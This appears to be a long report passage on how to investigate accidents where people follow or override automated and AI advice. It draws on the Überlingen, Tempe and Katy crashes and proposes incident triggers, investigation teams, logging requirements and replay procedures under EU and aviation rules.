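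The controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice managers had tolerated for years on quiet nights. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, and he didn't know that this removed a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. The main telephone lines were off and the backup was faulty, so his seven attempts to call another airport about a delayed Airbus failed and took up much of his attention. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

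### How the BFU treated the captain's choice

The BFU had unusually good evidence. It recovered the data and voice recorders from both aircraft, along with radio and radar recordings. Fire and impact had destroyed the Boeing's TCAS computer, but the Tupolev's held essential data on both aircraft. The controller cooperated and gave four interviews. EUROCONTROL specialists ran three simulations and confirmed that TCAS had worked as designed. If both crews had followed its first instructions accurately, the aircraft would have passed safely.

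The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller's late instruction, and the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending against the advisory. It also named systemic causes, including the staffing in Zurich and the contradictory rules on TCAS. It found that the Boeing's crew had reacted correctly. They still died, because the manoeuvre TCAS gave them was safe only if the other crew also complied.

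The BFU wrote that, from the captain's point of view, one could understand why he thought his decision was right. It offered three possible reasons: he may have trusted controllers and been disinclined to question them, doubted that TCAS entitled him to disobey one, or not known that TCAS normally gives the other aircraft the opposite instruction. The BFU could not determine which of these applied, or whether several did. His words on the voice recording show which instruction he followed, but not why.

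The order of events probably mattered too. The crew had seen the other aircraft on their display and had been discussing it for more than a minute when the controller's instruction seemed to settle what to do. The BFU assumed that the crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

### What the rules required

Pilots could find support for either choice in the rules of the time. ICAO's operating procedures left them free to exercise their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a traffic conflict, but ICAO warned them in a technical annex against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory. Controllers' instructions were binding in principle, and the manufacturer of TCAS described the device as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's operating manual ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision, but elsewhere prohibited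 manoeuvres opposite to an advisory.

The BFU quoted both the prohibition and the passages that conflicted with it, and treated the resulting confusion as a cause of the accident. If it had quoted only the prohibition, it could have presented the captain's decision as a plain violation.

The captain was already close to a double bind. If he had climbed and the flight had ended badly, critics could have cited the passages that gave controllers priority. The manufacturer had warned that "fear of later scrutiny by authorities" could make crews reluctant to follow TCAS.

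Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow advisories even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless complying would be too dangerous. In 2004 it also asked for uniform rules forbidding pilots to manoeuvre against an advisory. According to Code7700, a pilot's website, ICAO now agrees that TCAS takes priority over air traffic control.

The legal consequences fell mainly on Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company that employed the controller. The Tupolev's pilots had died in the collision, and in February 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in it killed the controller. In 2006, a German court ruled that Germany was liable to the Tupolev's operator because it had handed control of its airspace to a foreign company without a proper legal basis. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide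 and acquitted four others. Skyguide accepted the BFU's criticism of its training and safety management, as reported in FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

### What carries over to a learning system

TCAS is conventional automation, and its designers had specified the conditions for each instruction, so investigators could work out why it never reversed its advice even though both aircraft were descending. TCAS could tell the crews to swap directions only if several conditions held. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, and at least four had to remain before the predicted collision. One aircraft also had to be more than 100 feet above or below the other in the new direction. The BFU concluded that the conditions had not been met.

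EUROCONTROL also simulated a modified version of TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. That version would have issued a reversal, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. Investigators could run a similar replay with a learning system if somebody had kept the exact version and its inputs, but they would probably not have a list of conditions that explained the result.

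The rule that pilots should obey the machine does not transfer easily either. The BFU argued that a pilot who receives an advisory has no better basis for a decision than TCAS. The two aircraft were closing at about 700 knots in the dark, and neither crew could have judged the danger by eye until the last few seconds. In the diversion event, the captain's radar shows a possible storm that the adviser may have missed. TCAS also depends on both crews complying, whereas an airport recommendation usually doesn't depend on another crew following matching advice.

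The problem of timing does carry over to AI. A recommendation that arrives after a crew has started to act may get less attention than the same one ten seconds earlier. People outside the cockpit may also not know what the machine has advised. The Zurich controller repeated his order to descend because the crew had not answered the first one, and he did not know that TCAS was advising them to climb. Crews had to report advisories by radio, and the Boeing's crew, whose copilot was away from his seat when the advisory came, took 23 seconds to do so.

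### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed a woman as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

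The car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. According to Smart Cities Dive, the software didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it failed to recognise that she was walking into the car's path.

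The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's developers had disabled its emergency steering and braking because these sometimes behaved erratically, and the car did not brake hard. The software alerted the operator only about 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from the woman. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own automatic braking, which Streetsblog USA reports was incompatible with the self-driving system, so in practice only the operator could brake in an emergency.

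The operator was not watching the road. She told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's screen and had not used either of her phones until after the crash, according to their preliminary report. Fortune (2019) reported that investigators later concluded she had been watching a video on a phone.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the self-driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak oversight of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all of them to an inadequate safety culture. Complacency was foreseeable, because people who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop paying attention. Yet less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from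 two to one. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB's statement of "probable cause" does not assign blame, but it put the operator first and the company's decisions second, and a reader could easily take that order as a ranking of fault. The NTSB's recommendations went well beyond the operator. One asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to require companies testing such vehicles to submit safety self-assessments (quoted in NHTSA's reply, 2020).

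Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with the victim's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash.

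The prosecutor's decision about Uber may have been legally correct, since a poor safety culture is not in itself a crime. But anyone who followed only the criminal case would learn little about the disabled automatic braking or the missing second operator.

The Tempe crash fits the definition of following an AI only loosely. The operator let the software act, but she had no recommendation to consider and received no useful warning. She also wasn't in much of a double bind, since it is hard to see why anyone would have blamed her if she had looked up and braked for the woman. Investigators had to explain why she wasn't watching the road and why Uber had relied so heavily on her to watch it.

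### Katy, 2026

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where traffic had to turn right. The car went straight on and hit a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, data from the car indicated that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

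Tesla had given much the same account weeks earlier. Three days after the crash, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote on X that the driver had overridden the system and reached 73 mph, and that the accelerator stayed pressed after the impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the post and reported that, according to police, the driver was not drunk and was cooperating.

Avila's daughter and son-in-law sued the driver and Tesla on 23 June, arguing that the company was at least partly responsible, according to ABC13 Houston's *Crash victim's family files lawsuit against Tesla, driver* (2026). On 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published anything, prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, which carries two to 20 years in prison. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reports that, according to the charging document, he had searched online in the weeks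 before the crash for complaints that Full Self-Driving was not aggressive enough. Such prosecutions are rare. Marquette University Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026) notes that its author knew of only one earlier example.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) took the pedal data as a sign that the software was not to blame. The NTSB has not drawn that conclusion, and its preliminary report left every aspect of the crash under investigation and did not name a probable cause. NHTSA has also opened an investigation. Neither agency appears to have published further findings by early December 2026, and there are no reports of a verdict in the criminal case.

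### Why the Katy override may not be a double bind

The pedal data from Katy show what the driver's foot did but not why, since several different reasons could produce the same data. The reason is uncertain even though Katy looks like the clearest override of the three cases, because the NTSB used the word "override".

He may have found the car too slow and wanted to speed it up. The online searches fit this explanation, but they took place before the day of the crash and don't show what he was thinking at 8:03 p.m. He may instead have meant to brake. Drivers sometimes confuse the pedals, and one who believes he is braking may push harder as the car speeds up. That could also explain why the pedal stayed down after the impact. A sudden medical problem could have had a similar effect. Or he may have reacted badly to something the car did that he thought was dangerous.

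Only the last of these resembles a double bind, in which either choice risks blame. If he pressed the wrong pedal or lost consciousness, he did not choose to override anything. If he was simply impatient, he could have let the car carry on and turn right, and nothing published so far suggests this would have ended in a crash.

More data could change this assessment. The preliminary report omits how long the driver held the pedal down, whether the software was still steering, and what route it had planned through the junction. If the software was about to drive through the junction without turning, the driver had a reason to intervene, though flooring the accelerator would still be hard to justify.

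Even if the driver was entirely at fault, a safety investigator would still ask whether a car should accept full acceleration on a 30 mph street that is about to end when its driver-assistance system is on. The answer might prevent another death, whether or not a jury convicts the driver.

### Gaps the three cases expose

The main gap is evidence about people's reasons. Investigators at Überlingen had a cockpit recording but still could not choose between three explanations. At Tempe, investigators had the operator's explanation, but other evidence contradicted it. In the Katy case, the published evidence on the driver's reasons is mostly old internet searches and a pedal position. An AI adviser could add to this problem because investigators would also want to know why the software made its recommendation.

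Investigators also lacked evidence of what people could see and hear. At Überlingen, the BFU could not determine the range setting of the Boeing's traffic display, so it could not tell whether the pilots could have spotted the Tupolev before TCAS warned them. It recommended that control centres record background sound at controllers' desks, and that the Zurich centre be able to reconstruct exactly what was on a controller's screen. Investigators would find it similarly hard to judge a crew's decision to reject an AI's advice without knowing what the screen had shown the crew.

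Another gap is the evidence on what would have happened if the person or the machine had acted differently. EUROCONTROL, which had not built TCAS, tested this for Überlingen. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its updated software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may be true, but Uber had an obvious interest in the result. Nobody has yet published a comparable test for Katy.

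All three investigations began only after someone had died, although there had been a warning before Überlingen. In May 2001, the same controller had let two aircraft come too close together while working alone. Swiss investigators attributed the incident partly to his misjudging the distance needed, a mistake made worse by the lack of a colleague to check the traffic. His employer held a 30-minute debriefing, kept no record of it, and added a distance scale to the radar screens. Fourteen months later he was again working alone, and the reduced radar mode had removed the scale.

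## Which events to investigate and who should do it

Aviation authorities must investigate serious incidents, in which an accident was highly probable, as well as fatal crashes. That threshold still leaves out most of the events that would show whether people are right to follow an AI or to override it. But investigating more events takes more staff, and many authorities already struggle to finish their reports.

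### Why harm is too narrow a threshold

Suppose crews consult the diversion adviser 1,000 times, following it 900 times and overriding it 100 times, and three of the follows and one of the overrides end in an accident. That is 1 accident in 300 follows, compared with 1 in 100 overrides. An investigator who sees only the four accidents may still conclude that following the adviser is riskier, because three of the four crews had followed it. Even the rates could mislead, because captains probably override more often in bad weather. To find out whether the overrides were sensible, somebody has to examine some that ended safely, as well as cases where the adviser recommended a bad airport and the crew noticed in time.

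Investigating only events above a harm threshold discards a lot of evidence. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), staff in England's National Health Service report more than two million safety incidents a year, and only about 50,000 of these cause moderate or severe harm or death. There are far fewer records of industrial robot accidents. A search of the US workplace safety regulator's database found 43 accidents since 1984, 29 of them fatal. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of robot accidents are fatal, so the database presumably misses most of the milder ones. Records for surgical robots are more complete. Between 2000 and 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration collected reports of 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, which researchers could compare with 1.75 million operations.

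Near misses can also reveal a problem in time to act on it, as the Zurich controller's 2001 incident might have done before the Überlingen collision.

### Five triggers

The triggers in this table are a proposal, and no authority has adopted them as a list.

| Trigger | Example | Position under EU aviation rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harm after a follow | The crew diverts to A as advised and meets windshear | An accident, so the authority must investigate |
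| Harm after an override | The captain flies to B instead and overruns the runway | An accident, so the authority must investigate |
| Disputed transfer of control | The tower assistant carries out a proposal after the controller says nothing, and the controller denies having agreed | Reportable if it could have endangered an aircraft |
| Near miss | The captain rejects A, and another crew then reports severe windshear there | Reportable, but the authority must investigate only if an accident was highly probable |
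| AI available but switched off | A busy controller sends two aircraft to the same runway while the assistant is off | Depends on the danger, and no rule tells investigators to ask about the AI |

Disputed transfers should be a separate trigger for investigation because accidents may cluster around the moments when people step in. Winfield and colleagues cite a study of 25 severe accidents in Finland involving robots and similar machines. Only about a fifth happened while the machine was running automatically without interruption, and many happened while someone was fixing a problem. Factory robots are very different from cockpit advisers, but an investigator would want to know whether aviation has a similar pattern.

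The near-miss trigger should cover mistaken overrides as well as good ones. A captain who rejects the AI's sound advice and lands at a worse airport without an accident has a strong incentive not to report it, unlike one who avoids a storm by overriding the AI. If only the good overrides are reported, overriding will look safer than it is.

A switched-off AI is an awkward case because there was no advice to follow or override. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, Kirwan notes that aviation's safety systems usually stay on at all times, and that optional ones fit poorly with current certification. Investigators should first ask why the AI was off, because a controller who switched it off after a string of poor suggestions made a different decision from one who forgot about it. A switched-off AI should trigger an investigation only when there was harm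 or a near miss, since otherwise every uneventful shift without the AI would qualify.

National authorities could not investigate all these events, but they wouldn't need to. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines and hospitals already run hundreds or thousands of their own investigations each year, and these take days or weeks rather than months or years. The authority could investigate accidents and serious incidents, leave the rest to the operator's safety department, and check a sample of that department's work. It should also take over any case where the main issue is the operator's own instructions about using the AI, because the operator would otherwise be judging itself.

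Operators could find many of these events by searching the AI's logs for overrides, without waiting for reports. But Kirwan says managers must make sure that AI assistants don't act as "snitches", and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026) warns that employees may lose trust if they see the use of operational data as surveillance. An airline that searches its logs should therefore keep the results within its safety department, away from line managers and disciplinary procedures.

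### What existing duties cover

Aviation's occurrence reporting comes closest to what is needed. In the EU, pilots, controllers and other staff must report listed events that could endanger an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt. They normally have 72 hours to do so, and their organisation then has another 72 hours to pass the report to the authority. These reports would be much more useful if the form had one more question, on whether an AI was available, whether it was on, and whether the person followed or overrode it.

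Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act instead makes the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, responsible for reporting serious incidents to national authorities and then investigating them. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days if someone died. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that might affect a later analysis of the causes.

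Near misses don't count as serious incidents under the Act. Article 73 may also fail to cover harmful overrides, because the duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI and the harm. If the captain rejects the adviser's recommendation and runs off the runway at B, the developer can argue that its product had nothing to do with the accident. But the captain may have rejected the recommendation because the adviser had given bad advice the week before.

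The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system closer to air accident investigation. It provides for government-appointed inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, with legal powers to obtain evidence. Their purpose is to understand and reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

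The inspectors' remit covers only vehicles that the government has authorised to drive themselves without a person monitoring them. The Tesla in the Katy crash would fall outside it because its driver had to supervise the car the whole time. But an authorised car can ask the person in the driving seat to take over, and that person becomes responsible for the driving after a set transition period. The inspectors will probably have to deal with disputes about whether the person had enough warning.

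### How far the AI Act reaches

Article 73 does not apply to an AI adviser in an airliner. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to AI in products covered by certain EU laws, including those on aviation, cars and trains. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not include Article 73 among them.

The Omnibus affects aviation indirectly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements cover matters such as logging and human oversight, but not incident reporting. For machinery, the Omnibus requires the Commission to write rules that also reflect Article 73, to apply by 2 August 2028. The maker of an AI-controlled warehouse machine may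 therefore face a reporting duty modelled on Article 73, while the developer of a cockpit adviser will have only aviation's older reporting rules to follow.

Article 73 adds little in medicine either. If the AI is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires the provider to report only breaches of fundamental rights. A missed brain bleed falls under medical-device law instead.

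Article 73 seems to have no practical effect before December 2027. It nominally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

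### Who should be on the team

Winfield and colleagues proposed a team of five to investigate robot accidents. Three members would be independent: a lead investigator with experience of accidents, an expert on how people and robots interact, and an expert on robot hardware and software. The other two would be a senior manager from the place where the accident happened and a senior engineer from the robot's manufacturer.

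An investigation of the diversion event would need similar people. The lead investigator would run the inquiry, and a human-factors specialist would work out what the crew could see and had time to consider. A data scientist would examine the adviser's model, its training data and the inputs it received that day. The domain expert would be a pilot who flies the same type of aircraft, who would judge whether the recommendation and the captain's response made sense. The airline would explain how it trained crews to use the adviser, and the developer would explain how the adviser worked.

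*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that showed the need for a separate domain expert. In February 2024, the researchers staged an accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory with a powered suit that helps the wearer lift things. Volunteers played warehouse staff and improvised their lines. Only the man wearing the suit knew the whole story in advance. The two investigators, also volunteers, arrived after the accident and knew only what type of robot it involved.

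In the story, Paul, who wears the suit, argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps lifting boxes without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and he says the suit stopped him from raising his hands. His senior manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

The investigators inspected the scene and the suit, interviewed everyone involved, and then read the suit's data log. They concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power while Paul was lifting, which the organisers had planned. They could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike, partly because a fault on the day left the log without data from the sensors on his muscles.

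Afterwards, the investigators said that they had struggled to interpret the log and wished they had had an exoskeleton expert to ask the manufacturer detailed questions. They also thought they should have read the log before the interviews to ask better questions, although they warned that a log is an incomplete record and can be too persuasive.

The trial showed that investigators could use a log to correct a plausible but mistaken account from a witness. It did not test the full team of five, and the accident involved a loss of power rather than bad advice from an AI. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the 2020 proposal. The same project, RoboTIPS, ran two other mock investigations, of a care robot in 2022 and a toy robot dog in 2023. The project reported that the investigators correctly worked out the care robot's role and the cause of the toy's misbehaviour.

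The trial also raises a doubt about the 2020 proposal, which would have put a senior manager and a manufacturer's representative on the investigation team. In the trial, the people in these roles were witnesses. The manager had blamed Paul's state of mind, so as a team member he would have helped decide whether his own explanation was right.

### The developer's place

The case for including the developer is practical. Winfield and colleagues note that investigators of self-driving car crashes had to involve the manufacturers to understand the software and get data out of proprietary recorders. With a learned model, the developer may be the only party that can run the exact version involved or knows what data it was trained on.

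The developer also has a strong interest in the result, because it may face lawsuits and lose sales if the investigators find fault with its system. The developer can influence the findings without lying, by suggesting which tests to run or explaining a strange output in the most favourable way, and the rest of the team may not know enough to object.

Transport investigators have some experience with this conflict. The NTSB lets manufacturers take part in fact-finding but not in the analysis. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash before the investigators had checked it. (Tesla said that it had chosen to withdraw.)

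A similar arrangement would suit an AI developer. Its engineers would supply the system, answer questions and run tests. However, the independent data scientist would choose the tests, write them down before hearing the developer's explanation, and watch the engineers run them. The developer could comment on the draft report on the same terms as the participating states. The airline should have the same status, since it also has an interest in whether the report faults its training or the captain.

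### Getting access to the model

This arrangement works only if the developer cooperates or the law compels it to. EU law gives air accident investigators a right to relevant information and records held by the aircraft's manufacturer and operator, among others. It does not expressly mention companies that supply only an AI model, and a right to records may not include a right to run the model on new inputs.

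The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. This is roughly the kind of power accident investigators need, but it does not generally extend to AI in regulated products such as aircraft, and the Office may use what it learns only to enforce the AI Act. Aviation authorities would need their own equivalent power. Alternatively, EASA could refuse to certify an AI adviser unless its supplier agreed in advance to give investigators access.

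AI companies already give outsiders some access to their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Such testing makes it harder for a developer to argue that outside access is not feasible. But the testing is voluntary, so the developer can decide whom to admit and what they may examine. Accident investigators need access to everything relevant to the accident, even if the developer objects. They could agree to protect trade secrets, but the developer should not have the final say on what the report leaves out.

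### Publishing the reports

Other crews can learn from an investigation only if they can read its findings. In November 2026, an IATA executive complained that authorities publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules (Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say*, 2026). China, for example, has yet to publish a final report on the 2022 crash of a China Eastern flight.

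The head of the Flight Safety Foundation said that authorities usually blame a shortage of staff with the right expertise. Some cases are also politically sensitive because investigators suspect that someone brought the aircraft down on purpose. Accidents involving AI are likely to worsen the staff shortage, since few authorities can expect to employ their own machine learning specialists. Smaller countries could share a pool of data scientists, much as German investigators relied on EUROCONTROL to simulate the Überlingen collision.

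Delay could also do more damage when an AI is involved. Hundreds of aircraft may carry the same version of an AI adviser, so a flaw that misled one crew could mislead another the next day. Investigators could warn other airlines before finishing their analysis, by publishing a short notice as soon as they have established which version was in use, what it recommended and in what conditions.

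## What evidence to keep and how far to trust each account

To explain the captain's choice in the diversion event, investigators need to know what the adviser recommended, how much of it the crew saw, and what the crew did next. Much of this evidence will be gone within hours unless somebody arranged beforehand to record it. Investigators will also hear an explanation from the crew and perhaps one from the AI, and either could be wrong.

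### Eight kinds of evidence

The list in this table is a proposal, and no regulator has adopted it. Airliners already carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The first stores measurements such as speed, heading and the position of the controls, and the second stores speech and alarms. The last column shows how much of the evidence these two recorders would hold.

| Evidence | A question it answers in the diversion event | On the two existing recorders? |
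|---|---|---|
| The AI's inputs | Did the adviser receive any data about the storm cell near A? | No |
| Its exact version and settings | Which model made the recommendation, and do other aircraft carry it? | No |
| Its output and stated confidence | Did A win clearly or by a narrow margin? | Only if a pilot read it aloud |
| What the screen showed, and when | Could the captain have seen how old the weather data was? | No |
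| Options it did not show | Had it ranked B second, or ruled it out? | No |
| The crew's actions, with times | Did the captain look at the adviser's reasons before turning? | The turn, but probably not the taps on the adviser's screen |
| The crew's conversation | Did anyone mention the radar return? | Yes, if they said it aloud |
| Their training on the system | Had the airline told them which weather data the adviser uses? | No |

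The two recorders would show that the aircraft turned towards B and that the captain said something about weather, but not whether the adviser had information about the storm, which is probably the most important fact in the case. They would also not capture the captain silently pointing at the radar. A summary of a recorder standard on GlobalSpec gives the similar example of a crew member pointing at a faulty gauge. In 2018, ICAO adopted provisions for recording how crews interact with their displays, and GlobalSpec notes that lightweight recorders can now film the cockpit or capture the screen. Investigators still have little experience with such recordings.

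Investigators need to know which options the adviser did not show the crew, because safety may not be its only goal. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, crews choosing a new airport consider fuel, runways, whether the airline has a maintenance contract there, and how easily passengers can continue their journey. Suppose the adviser rated airport B as slightly safer but put airport A first because of connecting flights. The crew would see only that A came first. Investigators would need the full ranking and the weight of each factor to discover that the airline's commercial priorities had influenced the recommendation.

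All the records also need to share one clock. At Überlingen the controller's instruction came seven seconds before the TCAS instruction, and that sequence probably affected what the crew did. If the adviser's clock were ten seconds off, investigators could not tell whether the captain turned before or after a warning appeared.

Training records are easy to overlook because they are not in the wreckage. Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) point out in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* that air traffic controllers receive no formal training in machine learning. They argue that it is hard to blame controllers for decisions about an AI if their employer never trained them properly. An investigator should therefore collect the versions of the course material and operating manual in use on the day of the accident, along with any notices about known faults.

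Some evidence may be too intrusive to collect routinely. The HAIKU assistant for startled pilots tracks the pilot's eyes, heart rate and breathing. A record of eye movements could show whether the captain looked at the radar return, though not whether they understood it. But Kirwan notes that pilots may object to these recordings because the data could raise doubts about their medical fitness to fly.

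### Black boxes for machines that decide

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", a recorder modelled on those in aircraft. They call it ethical because they think it would be unethical not to have one. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the box continuously records what the robot senses, what it does and its internal status, and timestamps each entry. It should also record the AI's high-level decisions. If the robot takes spoken commands, the box should ideally keep both the raw audio and the text the software recognised, so investigators can tell a wrong command from a correct one that the software transcribed incorrectly.

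Their invented example shows how such a record helps. An elderly woman falls at home and her care robot does not raise the alarm. A paramedic recalls the robot moving about aimlessly. The box shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's network and was playing spoken requests for help with the problem. It has no entry for the fall, which suggests the robot never detected it.

Recorders have limited space and overwrite their oldest data. Winfield and colleagues put the usual capacity at 17 to 25 hours for a flight data recorder and as little as 30 seconds for the equivalent in a car. If the captain rejected the adviser's recommendation because it had suggested a closed airport the week before, neither recorder would still hold that earlier recommendation. An airline would need to keep a longer record on the ground, which it could do by copying the adviser's log after each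 flight.

EASA comes closest to specifying what an AI in a cockpit should record. Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not law, calls for recording to start automatically no later than the AI itself and to continue for as long as the AI operates. After an accident, the data should allow investigators to:

- reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs;
- find any point at which cooperation between the AI and its user broke down, if necessary with the help of voice recordings or images of the user's workstation;
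- identify any unexpected behaviour by the AI that helps to explain the accident.

An airborne system should store this data in memory that can survive a crash and retain the data for long periods without power. The developer should supply tools that make the data readable to people. Such tools would have helped the volunteers in the exoskeleton trial, who struggled to interpret the suit's log.

EASA expects this guidance to apply to every level of AI, with stricter demands for more critical systems, so a developer could not avoid it by giving its product a low rating. This matters especially for diversion assistants, because EASA uses one as an example of category 1B, while Kirwan rated the HAIKU version as high as 2B.

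EASA's recording guidance has some gaps. EASA wants an AI to indicate how confident it is in each output and to check whether its inputs fall within the range its developer can vouch for. But the guidance lists the results as data for routine safety monitoring, which does not require a crash-protected recorder. A severe crash might therefore destroy a warning that the AI was operating outside its limits, unless the designer used one protected recorder for everything. The guidance also does not expressly mention recording the model's version or the options it discarded.

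### What Article 12 of the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Like the Act's other rules for high-risk systems, this one does not apply before December 2027.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log contents for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, such as software that recommends whom to hire, the article does not specifically require a record of who accepted or rejected the output.

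*Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes how this gap can arise. A software team spent about 32 working hours setting up a logging tool and could then trace errors through its AI system. But the logs identified only the customer organisation, not the individual overseeing the AI. Adding names would have meant redesigning how users log in, and might have raised privacy concerns. A similar log at an airline would show that somebody had dismissed the recommendation, but not which pilot.

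*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording each transfer of authority, each point at which a person checked the AI's work, any attempt to clear up a misunderstanding, and who made the final decision. It illustrates the idea with an invented hiring case and a Canadian dispute over an airline's chatbot, but does not show that it works in a real investigation. Such a record would still suit the tower assistant well, because it should show whether the controller approved a proposal or simply didn't respond, while an ordinary log might show only that the assistant carried it out.

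*Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, that requires logs of certain AI actions to identify the person who approved each action. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, to accompany the AI Act. Its contents list includes events that would help to analyse hazardous situations. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the public could comment on the draft until 20 August 2026.

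Article 12 applies to airliners only through aviation rules, which must take the Act's technical requirements into account. Two useful provisions are in a different part of the Act and may not be carried over into those rules. One requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and the other gives authorities access on request to logs that the provider controls. EASA could write equivalents for aviation, preferably with a longer retention period. An accident triggers an immediate duty to preserve evidence, but a near miss may seem unimportant until another crew has the same experience eight months later.

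Keeping all the evidence forever would create privacy problems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to people who don't need to see them. It recommends limiting who may use the data and for what purpose, and providing a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires.

### How to replay the decision

With the right records, investigators can run the AI again and see what it does. EUROCONTROL did something similar with TCAS after Überlingen, but no authority has a standard procedure for learned systems. This one is a proposal:

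1. Freeze the version. The investigators take a copy of the trained model, the surrounding software and all the settings, and prevent anyone from changing it.
2. Restore the inputs. They feed in exactly the data that the adviser received, including any errors and missing values. Corrected weather data would show what the adviser should have known, which is a separate question.
3. Run it many times without changes. If the output does not match the one on record, something is missing, and the investigators need to find out what before going further.
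4. Change one input at a time. They note whether the recommendation changes, and also whether the stated confidence does.

EASA's plans make the first step easier. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency proposes for now to prohibit safety-related AI that keeps learning in use. The model on the aircraft should therefore be the one the developer released, unless someone has installed an update since the accident.

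The results in this table are invented, to show how investigators might interpret a replay of the diversion event.

| Change to the recorded inputs | Recommendation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | A in all 300 runs | The copy reproduces the original, and chance played little part |
| Add the storm cell near A | A, with the same confidence | The adviser makes no use of this kind of weather data |
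| Make the runway at B dry | B | The wet runway counted decisively against B |
| Remove passengers' connections | A | Connecting flights did not decide the matter |

If 300 runs all give the same answer, the chance that another run would give a different one is probably below 1%. (A common rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of runs to get a 95% upper limit.) The storm result would be the most useful to the captain, because it would mean the radar showed something the adviser could not take into account. It would also justify warning other airlines immediately.

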